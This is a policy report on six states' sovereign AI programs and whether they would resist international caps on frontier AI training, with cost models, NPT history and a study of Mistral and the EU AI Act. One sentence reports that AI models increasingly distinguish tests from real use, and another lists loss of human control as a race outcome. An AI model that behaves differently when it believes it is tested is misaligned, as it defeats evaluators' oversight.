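# Sovereign AI programs in six near-frontier states and their stance on limits to frontier AI

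## Background: national AI programs and what a limit on frontier AI would be

Sovereign AI commonly refers to a government's effort to keep the computing power, models or data behind artificial intelligence under national control. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the strongest AI models, and since 2023 dozens of other governments have started funding their own AI programs. France, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Japan have gone further than most. Over the same period, researchers have drafted treaties that would limit how powerful AI models may become, because they think the most powerful ones could be dangerous. Depending on its wording, such a limit could prevent states that are behind from catching up. This possibility is the basis for the claim that the states just behind the leaders will resist limits most strongly.

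### Frontier models and why they take so many chips

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides into two main stages. In pre-training, the developer spends weeks or months running billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model gets something wrong. In post-training, which uses less computing, the developer refines the model by showing it worked examples from some field, or by rewarding it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check.

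The frontier is the capability level of the strongest models at a given date, so it moves. The biggest cause has been growth in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit of compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single multiplication or addition.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, puts 10²² FLOP at about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what goes into AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50,000 times as much. Sixteen H100s would need more than 900 years for that run, and 100,000 of them would need eight weeks if they lost no time coordinating. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, a figure from Epoch AI's *What you need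 to know about AI chips*, 100,000 chips cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Bengio and colleagues can give a lower figure for developing a leading system, hundreds of millions of dollars, because the chips can be used for other work after the run. The true record is probably higher than Grok 4's, which dates from 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size of several of their most demanding models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

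For a state that wants to catch up, the rate of change is as much of a problem as the sum. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in frontier training compute at five times a year since 2020, and growth in training cost at 3.5 times a year. It also estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. If the trend held, a government that planned such a site around today's frontier would open it when the frontier took about 25 times as much compute.

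### Open weights, adapted models and models from scratch

A developer can keep a model's weights private and sell access over the internet, and it can cut off that access. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download the open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer has no practical way to take it back.

Open weights let a government build a national model cheaply by training a foreign one a little further on local languages, laws and documents. Chavez (2026) gives two examples from the Gulf in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM builds on Llama, from the American company Meta, and the UAE's K2-Think builds on Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nobody abroad can switch such a model off, but the next version depends on the foreign developer continuing to publish its weights. Chavez notes that Meta has called its Muse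 Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach.

The expensive alternative is a from-scratch model, which its developer trains without starting from another developer's weights. Distillation, in which a model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger one, blurs this distinction, because a model with entirely new weights may still get much of its ability from a foreign model.

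### The three layers of a sovereign AI program

Chavez is also one of three people who compile the fullest count of these efforts, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sorts government-backed projects into three layers:

- computing power, which CNAS calls infrastructure: data centres, supercomputers, and schemes that give domestic firms and researchers subsidised time on chips
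- models, whether from scratch or adapted
- data, such as national datasets and collections of text in a country's languages

The index leaves out the United States and China. To be included, a project needs a documented government commitment backed by material resources such as money, land or a block of chip time, a stated aim of treating domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, and actual work in at least one layer. Speeches and press-release partnerships do not qualify. The dollar minimums are deliberately low, at $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data, so that poorer countries are included. Because an entry can be a $4.2 million computing cluster at the University of Cape Town or a $3.54 billion cloud in Abu Dhabi, the number of projects a country has is a poor guide to its strength.

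CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts one sovereign AI project in January 2023 and 184 by mid-2026, across 67 countries. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 59 per cent of all projects are for infrastructure, 32 per cent for models and 9 per cent for data. Infrastructure accounts for 80 per cent of the projects that governments launched in the first half of 2026.

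CNAS's figures for models trained from scratch differ slightly. Its August 2026 commentary puts them at about 40 per cent of model projects, a new high, while its index page lists 21 of roughly 63, or a third. Projects that train one model from scratch and adapt another may explain the gap; Chavez found four of these in the January 2026 data. On either figure, most national models are built on foreign weights or on weights whose origin their developers have not disclosed. Of the 25 projects that name a base model, 14 use Llama.

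Forty per cent of the countries in the index back a single project, and CNAS finds only a handful of jurisdictions running programs in all three layers, naming India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, though that total mixes signed contracts and actual spending with plans that may never be carried out.

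These programs depend on American suppliers. Nvidia provides the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects, and more than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, usually an American one. A government with a national data centre can do without American cloud companies but still needs American chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the usual outcome "partial sovereignty", meaning that a country controls some layers, often data and language models, and relies on foreigners for others. It estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for all other countries.

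### Why these six, and how near is "near-frontier"

A near-frontier state is one whose developers train general-purpose models behind the frontier, or one that is buying the means to do so. The more usual label is "middle power", but a middle power need not train any models, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that scholars have not settled on a definition. This report compares France, India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Japan because they all pay for both chips and models but do so in different ways. Britain, Germany and Canada could arguably be included too. France relies on a private company, South Korea runs a contest, India and Japan subsidise computing for domestic developers, and the two Gulf states offer energy and capital in exchange for American chips. The six also differ in wealth, in how much they depend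 on Washington and in how far behind the frontier they are. If they still take similar positions on limits, their shared near-frontier status might be the reason, whereas different positions would have to be explained by other factors.

Their motives also differ. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) finds that Japan's strategy puts economic growth first and India's puts public services first. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and South Korea each seek advantage or independence in the rivalry between the United States and China, and France wants to be an AI "powerhouse" with research in a limited number of fields. In Chatham House's view, only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. Chavez considers the same governments more ambitious, and lists Japan, India and South Korea (with Germany) as pursuing from-scratch models aimed at the frontier.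 The disagreement matters because a state that never meant to reach the frontier would lose little from a limit on frontier AI.

"Near-frontier" is a generous label for several of the six states. Stanford HAI counts models that Epoch AI's staff judge notable, for instance because they advanced the state of the art or drew many citations. For 2025 it credits the United States with 50, China with 30, South Korea with 5 and France with 1. India, Japan, the UAE and Saudi Arabia do not appear. The list covers only selected places, so their absence does not prove they had none, but it gives little reason to think they are close to the leaders. CNAS describes all the sovereign models trained from scratch as far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Even the larger ones were trained with little computing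 power by the leaders' standards. SK Telecom pre-trained A.X K1, a South Korean model with 519 billion parameters, on at most 1,536 chips, while Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) goes further and describes keeping pace in frontier training as unrealistic for a country that starts with little or no AI capability, because the gap is more likely to widen than to close. South Korea and France start with more capability than that. Saudi Arabia is much closer to that description and belongs in the group mainly because of what it is buying.

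### Kinds of limit

People who argue about "limits on AI" often have different rules in mind, and a state could sensibly accept one and fight another.

The mildest limit is a reporting threshold, a level of compute above which a developer must assess, document or report its model but may still build it. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a developer whose general-purpose model passes a set amount of training compute must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks. Several governments impose duties based on compute in this way, according to Epoch AI.

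A cap is a binding rule that forbids training or deploying models above some level of compute or capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone, with monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards. This is strict, since DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had already used three times that much compute for its V3 model before the draft appeared. The agreement would leave existing open-weight models in circulation because, according to the paper, there is no feasible way to stop people from using weights they have already downloaded. It would forbid only large modifications to these models, meaning post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

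A freeze is a cap that holds every state at its present level instead of a common one. Suppose all governments agreed that from 1 January no developer on their territory could train a model larger than the largest one already made there. An American company could keep training models the size of Grok 4, while a country without a large model could never train one. Lock-in is the lasting advantage such a rule gives to those ahead when it starts. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has roughly this form, since it recognised five nuclear-armed states and bound its other members not to acquire the weapons. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, borrowed some of the 1968 treaty's principles. A common cap can also cause lock-in if the leaders may keep using stronger models they trained before it took effect.

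A pause that binds only the leading countries has the opposite effect. If the United States and China agreed that their companies would train no larger models for a year, but other countries faced no such limit, developers in France and South Korea could spend the year catching up.

A limit can also ban a specific capability regardless of compute, for example by forbidding the release of any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The 2025 agreement limits compute only as a second choice to limiting capabilities. Compute is easier to police because a developer can calculate the size of a training run before it starts. Capabilities show up only in tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. But a compute limit becomes less effective over time as developers learn to build more capable models with the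 same compute. Stanford HAI reports that on several benchmarks, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

### The question

If fear of lock-in drives resistance to such limits, states just behind the leaders, such as France and South Korea, should object more than the United States and China do, and more than countries that train no models. Their objections should also depend on the type of limit. They should object most to a freeze, less to a common cap set well above their own models, and hardly at all to a reporting threshold, and they should welcome a pause that binds only the leaders. A government that opposes even a reporting threshold is probably worried about something other than its position relative to the leaders, such as the cost to its companies or its standing in Washington.

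## Why a state just behind the leaders might resist a cap, and why it might not

A government might have to choose between a cap binding every state and no cap at all. Without a cap, its developers would have some chance, *p*, of one day reaching the frontier, which would be worth *V* to the state after subtracting the cost. The state therefore expects to gain *p* × *V* from having no cap. But it would also suffer *h*, the harm a cap would have averted, such as a disaster caused by a very powerful model, and lose *a*, the value of the access to frontier models that a deal would have guaranteed to states that agreed not to build their own. The state has reason to resist the cap when *p* × *V* is greater than *h* + *a*.

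The table uses invented numbers to show how the sum works. V is 100 and h is 10 in every row.

| State | p | a | Gain from no cap (p×V) | Loss from no cap (h + a) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close follower | 0.4 | 5 | 40 | 15 | resists |
| Distant follower | 0.02 | 5 | 2 | 15 | accepts |
| Close follower, better access | 0.4 | 30 | 40 | 40 | no longer resists |

When a is 5, any state with a p above 0.15 resists. Raising a to 30 raises that threshold to 0.4, which is exactly the close follower's p. The follower is then indifferent, even though its distance from the frontier has not changed, and any further concession would win it over. If this calculation is roughly right, a treaty that only forbids things will meet more resistance from states like South Korea than one that also promises them a supply of models.

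### What the sum depends on

A state's lag is only a rough guide to p. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower, distinguishes calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from catch-up time, how many months the leader could stop and still be ahead. The two differ because the follower makes some of its progress by learning what the leader already knows, which it can no longer do if it overtakes. A state might therefore be only six months behind and still have a low p, because learning from the leader can bring it level but no further.

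Governments also disagree about V. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that the race middle powers can compete in, and even lead, is the one to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. A government that agrees will place a low value on building its own frontier model and a high value on access. Others may come to see AI as a winner-take-all contest, a concern raised in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). If V is 1,000 instead of 100, even the distant follower expects to gain 20 from having no cap, so it resists too.

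When a state weighs a treaty's offer of AI access, it should count only the access it could not get otherwise. The UAE, according to Chatham House, gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI, and it became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre initiative. Forethought recommends that other middle powers use the United States' need for their help against China as leverage. A state that can get access through such a bargain has less to gain from a treaty that offers the same thing.

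A formal model with two states gives a different answer about distance. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, have a Frontrunner and a Laggard each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a state wins by racing, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs both sides C. When the Frontrunner pauses, the Laggard prefers to pause as well only if

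C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

Here s is 0.85, the chance that a win by racing is safe, and P is the Frontrunner's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. B measures the boost from racing and equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about the technology. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, one of the cases Roussel and colleagues plot, two level states have a P of 0.5, and the Laggard pauses once C reaches about 1.6, meaning a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If P is 0.95, C has to reach 3.9 before the Laggard pauses. At that level, the Frontrunner would pause whatever the Laggard did. Roussel and colleagues call the outcome in which the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races "Subversion".

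In their model, a state that is further behind is harder to persuade, because a Laggard far behind will seldom win. Its racing will therefore seldom cause the catastrophe, and the danger does little to deter it. In the p×V sum, which treats h as fixed, a state that is further behind is easier to persuade.

The Laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model also gets nothing in return for pausing, and this matters more for the six states. At P = 0.95, racing raises the Laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent. At P = 0.999, racing raises that chance from 0.1 to about 0.4 per cent, and a small guaranteed reward would be worth more than that gain. A small reward could therefore persuade a distant follower to pause, but somebody has to offer it. Roussel and colleagues include only two players because computing power and talent are so concentrated, and they expect that more players would make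 a moratorium harder to sustain.

### The leader's sum

A leader is already at the frontier, so its calculation is different. Under a cap, it gives up further progress, worth g, but protects its lead, worth L, from a follower that has a chance p of catching up. It should resist when g is greater than h + p×L. A close follower therefore gives the leader a reason to accept a cap, even though being close gives the follower a reason to resist one. Suppose, again only for illustration, that g is 25, L is 50 and h is 10. If the follower is close (p = 0.4), h + p×L is 30, so the leader accepts the cap. If the follower is distant (p = 0.02), h + p×L is 11, so the leader refuses.

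But a leader can protect its lead without stopping its own work. Anthropic, an American frontier developer, wants its government to tighten export controls and act against distillation, and thinks this could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. Export controls lower the follower's p while barely reducing the leader's g, so a leader that cares mainly about staying ahead should prefer them to a cap.

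Further progress may also be worth far more than 25 to the leaders, in which case they would resist caps more than anyone. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in a June 2026 interview that an equal slowdown would hurt the United States most, because its whole strategy is a bet on very advanced AI, while China is catching up in chipmaking and in putting AI to use. If he is right, objections should rise with capability, with the United States objecting most, France and South Korea less, and Saudi Arabia less still. The lock-in argument implies the same order for France, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, but it also implies that the leaders would object less than the states just behind them. A finding that South Korea objects more than Saudi Arabia would therefore fit both theories, and only a comparison with the leaders can separate them.

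China is hard to place in this comparison because it is ahead of France but behind the United States. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. This applies the lock-in argument to the country with the best chance of catching up. The argument could be correct about China and still explain little about the six states, whose chances of catching up are much lower.

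### States that cannot win

Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens, writing for the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, put p close to zero for every middle power. They expect that once AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, the best AI will also produce the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow. A race between superpowers would end in one of three ways: one side gains a decisive advantage, humans lose control of the AI, or a state that is falling behind starts a major war by attacking first. All three would be disastrous for a country like Japan or France. With a tiny p and a very large h, the calculation favours prohibition for all six states, and South Korea's lead over Saudi Arabia hardly changes the result.

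If the simplest version of this theory were right, middle powers would call for a ban more loudly than the superpowers and organise one without waiting for them. But Amadori and colleagues also describe another course, the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that its patron wins. The wager succeeds only if the patron reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's sovereignty. If, for illustration, each of these had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the wager would succeed about 24 per cent of the time. A government might still choose this course if it thought a ban was unattainable, so its failure to support a ban publicly does not show that it thinks it could win the race itself.

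As an alternative to the wager, their second paper proposes a treaty that middle powers could start themselves. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to import their AI services. If a country continued dangerous research, penalties would rise in agreed steps to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence.

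Leicht thinks this cannot work. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, from early 2026, he says he sees no way the US government would let another country dictate what it does on AI. His main example of an attempt to constrain foreign developers is the European Union's AI Act. Its enforcement has been delayed several times, and he expects that any frontier developer that found a rule too burdensome would enlist Washington to get around it. He credits the coalition plan with honesty about what it would take to bind the United States. But he says the plan requires full commitment with no way to back out, while each member would do well by defecting. South Korea, for example, could wait until its partners had committed themselves and then offer Washington its cooperation in exchange for chips. Leicht also warns that safety advocates lose influence at home when they ask a government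 to use its scarce leverage on a global mission. He opposes the goal as well, and the subtitle of an essay in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics".

On defection, the proposers reply that the 20 per cent thresholds spare early signatories the full burden while the coalition is weak, and that a country that left would face the same trade restrictions as any other outsider because members impose penalties together. The plan requires the coalition to become large enough that each superpower could badly damage the other by joining it, but it does not require Washington to take orders. Leicht concedes that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain have real leverage, although he thinks using it would be economic suicide.

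The reply is weaker on how the coalition would get started and how long its leverage would last. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would almost meet the population threshold alone, but meeting the GDP threshold would take roughly the whole European Union plus India. Amadori and colleagues themselves think that South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands could only delay the superpowers, which would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. They add that a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach might accept any amount of economic isolation. For the plan to work, governments would therefore have to act early, when the danger is least obvious to them.

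If Leicht is right, none of the six really has the choice described at the start of this section. A state's support would not bring about a cap, so it would neither avert harm nor win guaranteed access, and its resistance would not prevent a cap that the superpowers wanted. What it says about caps would then commit it to little, and it would have more reason to consider how Washington will react than to consider its own p. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cautions that whether middle powers should legislate is a separate question from what they have enacted.

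### Patrons and inattentive governments

A middle power may follow the superpower it depends on. In AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), Leicht considers a future in which Washington and Beijing share their best chips and models only with trusted partners. A middle power would then have to choose a patron, make itself hard to replace and prove it could protect the chips and models it received. If the superpowers mainly wanted to sell AI, a middle power would have more freedom and could buy from both, much as India has tried to stay on workable terms with China while tying its economy to the United States.

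On this account, Japan, South Korea and the UAE, which depend on the United States, should become more or less open to limits as the American government does, even if their own AI programs stay the same. India and France, which guard their independence more closely, would move less. If the lock-in argument is right, a state's position should change mainly when its chance of catching up changes, or when someone offers it a better deal. The two theories are easiest to tell apart just after American policy changes, because no country's distance from the frontier changes much in a few weeks.

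The remaining possibility is that governments have hardly thought about caps. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap* (June 2025), argues that most middle powers underestimate how fast AI is advancing. His evidence is their reaction to the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips those in the lower tiers could import. It put India in the second tier and divided the European Union between tiers. Leicht had expected negotiation or outrage, but he found no meaningful public reaction and little attention from senior politicians. The exception was the UAE, which used its money and energy to negotiate better terms with the Trump administration. Quiet diplomacy would leave few public traces, so the silence is only weak evidence, and governments may have learned much since.

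For a government that expects slow progress, V, h and a are all small. If the close follower's numbers are divided by ten, the government still has a reason to resist, since 4 is greater than 1.5, but it has little reason to spend diplomatic effort on the matter. Such a government would talk about investment, jobs and the cost of regulation, and would seldom speak for or against caps. Leicht thinks a country that recognizes the stakes late might even try to slow AI down, by restricting exports that chipmakers need or by regulating AI heavily. In that case, recognizing the stakes would make it a supporter of limits. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that the uncertainty about superintelligence may be resolved only when it is too late to repair relations between the powers.

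### What four of the six did about the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-documented case of states deciding whether to accept a freeze. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) models the treaty as a contract that the nuclear powers offered to all other states. In the model, a state that signs gives up the value of keeping up with a rival, but saves the cost of building weapons and avoids the penalty for staying outside. It signs if the reward for doing so covers any net loss. Verdier argues that states with little to gain from keeping up with a rival joined on the treaty's general terms, while others needed a separate inducement, such as a superpower's promise to defend them. The nuclear powers, he argues, left out and sometimes punished states that would have required too large an inducement.

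Verdier tested this using the ratification dates of 157 countries, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers. All but six eventually ratified. A defence guarantee from a superpower raised a country's rate of ratification by 71 per cent, except under the Rio Pact in the Americas, and a lasting rivalry with a neighbour lowered it by 41 per cent. An increase of one standard deviation in income per head lowered the rate by 35 per cent, and the same increase in population lowered it by 23 per cent. Verdier uses income and population as proxies for the ability to afford a weapons program, so they are the closest measures in his data to p. The countries best able to build what the treaty forbade were slower to give it up, which is consistent with the lock-in argument.

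Fear of being locked into a lower rank cannot explain why France stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and had an open invitation from the treaty's founders to join as a nuclear power, so a freeze on new nuclear powers would have protected its position. It more likely stayed out because it did not want others to set its rules, and that motive might matter again for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for instance, would start with only the United States and China on its Executive Council.

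India is more like the close follower in the table. It exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, too late for the treaty to recognise it as a nuclear power, and has never signed. The sum leaves out domestic politics and prestige, which the Stimson Center raises alongside security as possible reasons for India's refusal. India later obtained a civil nuclear agreement with the United States without joining the treaty, so its refusal did not permanently block its access to civil nuclear technology. A government that expected the same to happen with AI would see less reason to accept a cap in exchange for access to models.

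Japan and South Korea both ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under American protection, but they had been protected for years by then, so protection cannot explain the timing. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, uses declassified documents to show that nuclear supplies mattered more at the decisive moment. In January 1972 President Nixon told Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, that Japan might take its time over ratifying to keep potential enemies worried. India's nuclear test then changed American policy. American officials began hinting that Japan's supplies of nuclear fuel and technology would be safer inside the treaty, Henry Kissinger made the link explicit in September 1975, and Japan ratified in June 1976. Japan's patron changed its mind at the same time as the supplies came under threat, so the case supports both the patron theory and the importance of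 supplies.

Canadian pressure led South Korea to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In January 1975 the Canadian foreign minister made the sale of a reactor conditional on ratification, and by late February Canadian diplomats had learned that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify. Many scholars had credited a US senator's resolution holding up an American reactor loan, but it was not introduced until March. South Korea ratified in April but continued its secret weapons program until December 1976. A government might likewise sign an AI treaty mainly to secure something it wants to buy, so its signature would be weak evidence of what it intends to give up.

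A cap on frontier AI would require a state to give up more than the nuclear treaty did. The treaty could offer help with nuclear power in return for giving up bombs. A cap could not separate civilian from military uses in this way, because the same model can write software, help to design drugs and help to plan an attack. A state that accepted a cap would lose industrial as well as military gains, so it would have to be offered correspondingly more in return. Japan in the 1970s could also be fairly sure of building a bomb if it decided to, because the requirements were not changing. South Korea cannot be sure of reaching the AI frontier however much it spends, because the leaders keep advancing. And the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on the treaty they were asking others to sign, whereas the United States and China have not agreed on a cap.

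## France: a private company with state backing, inside European law

The French program depends on one private company, Mistral AI, which Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded in Paris in April 2023 after leaving Google DeepMind and Meta. The state buys from Mistral, holds shares in it through a public bank and argues for the company's interests in Brussels. But France alone cannot write the rules for Mistral's models, because the European Union regulates them. The negotiations over those rules show how a near-frontier state behaves when it faces a binding law on its own developer.

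### Electricity, customers and capital

France produces more electricity than it uses. Testifying under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence on 12 May 2026, Mensch put the average surplus at nearly 9 gigawatts (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026, official transcript). About 70 per cent of the country's electricity is nuclear, so running a data centre there emits little carbon. At the Paris summit of February 2025, investors announced €109 billion for AI infrastructure in France. The flagship project, Campus IA at Fouju, south-east of Paris, would draw 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts. The deputy who represents the area told the inquiry that MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, had put in €35 billion.

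A data centre in France does not necessarily give France control of any computing power. Mensch said Mistral has only a tiny stake in Campus IA, and that part of the site will supply Mistral and another part the giant cloud companies. France cannot simply reserve its surplus electricity for European firms, because EU law requires neutral access to the grid. Mensch also estimated that electricity makes up about a tenth of the cost of AI services. If a country supplied only the power, about nine-tenths of the value would therefore go elsewhere.

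Mistral is building its own computing clusters because it wants to own more of the AI supply chain. RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* describes a €4 billion plan to reach 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030, though Mensch told the deputies that the gigawatt date was 2029. He also told them that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion over five years. That is roughly twice investors' valuation of the company in September 2026, so the plan needs far more money than Mistral has raised.

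Some of Mistral's money comes from customers, including the government's digital directorate, the national employment agency, the armed forces, and large French companies such as TotalEnergies and BNP Paribas. France accounts for about 30 per cent of Mistral's revenue and Europe as a whole for 75 per cent. In November 2025 the French and German governments announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to improve public services. Science|Business reports that President Emmanuel Macron also asked large companies to adopt European AI products where competitive ones exist, and called for a European preference in public procurement. Customers also have their own reasons to buy from Mistral. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said companies in regulated industries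 worry most about losing access to closed models.

Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 and would spend €1 billion on research and development that year. Because it spends about as much on research as it hopes to earn, it has to keep raising capital. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, which Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the round, and *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, also took part, as did Nvidia, which makes the chips Mistral uses. In May, before this round, foreign investors held less than 30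 per cent of the company, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*.

### Large 4

The main result so far is Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters that Mistral trained from scratch. Mistral previewed it on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The model uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any given piece of text, which makes it cheaper to run. Training took about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Stock said that the cluster drew 10 megawatts, a fraction of what competitors use.

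Large 4 is much better than Mistral's earlier models. Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on different developers' models, combines nine tests into one index. Its *Mistral* page gives Large 4 a score of 26 and Medium 3.5 a score of 5. But Large 4 came tenth in one comparison of 23 models on that index (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). On an older version of the index, the preview of Large 4 ranked highest among models from outside the United States and China. It still trailed open models from four Chinese companies, according to *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026).

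Large 4 is strongest at coding. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that write and run code, Mistral reports 41 per cent for Large 4 and 40 per cent for GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open model. The closed American model Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. Stock also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart of Artificial Analysis' cyber index shows it at 51 per cent and two Chinese models at 56 and 57. Large 4 beat every other model on one cyber test, with 82 per cent. Maier notes that several leading closed models scored close to zero on that test because they refused the task, so the result partly measures whether a model is willing to attempt it.

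### What Mensch thinks Europe lacks

Mensch told deputies that Europe has talent but few other advantages. France has no large pension funds, so Mistral and the data-centre developers must look abroad for investments of tens of billions. The European market is also divided among about 60 telecoms operators, by his count, compared with three in America, so each European operator has a much smaller budget for AI. A company that expands across Europe has to open a new legal entity in each country and learn its labour and tax rules. Mensch called this lack of a single market the main regulatory burden, ahead of the AI Act or the data-protection law.

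He bases his deadline on France's electricity surplus. He expects American companies, which can afford to build data centres before they have customers, to take most of it within two years. After that, anyone who wanted more power would have to wait for new power stations. He therefore told the deputies that Europe must start investing hundreds of billions now, because in two years it would be too late. He wants governments to concentrate their purchases on European AI companies, so that those companies can borrow and build with more confidence.

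Mensch would profit from that policy, and some of his figures are hard to believe. He expects Europe to need 400 gigawatts for AI within about five years, more than the European Union's average electricity consumption for all uses today, which is around 300 gigawatts. He assumes that all of Europe will soon spend as much on AI, relative to wages, as Mistral does, but an AI company's spending is a poor guide to that of hospitals and farms. The claim about France's surplus is more modest and could hold even if demand grows much more slowly.

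If he is right about the surplus, Mistral's chance of catching up depends heavily on who gets sites and customers in the next two years. A cap on training would do little to reduce competition for them, because American companies would still want French electricity to run their existing models.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets basic duties for every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the Union. The developer must keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties. Large 4 may not qualify for this exemption, because any company that offers it as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence with this kind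 of condition is not open-source.

Above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, the Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", and open-source developers lose their exemption. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers just as capable. The developer then has to:

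- test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack

These duties took effect in August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

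Large 4 is probably above the threshold. Each of its training chips can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If 4,000 of them ran at a third of that speed for 60 days, they performed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. This rough estimate excludes any training beyond those 60 days.

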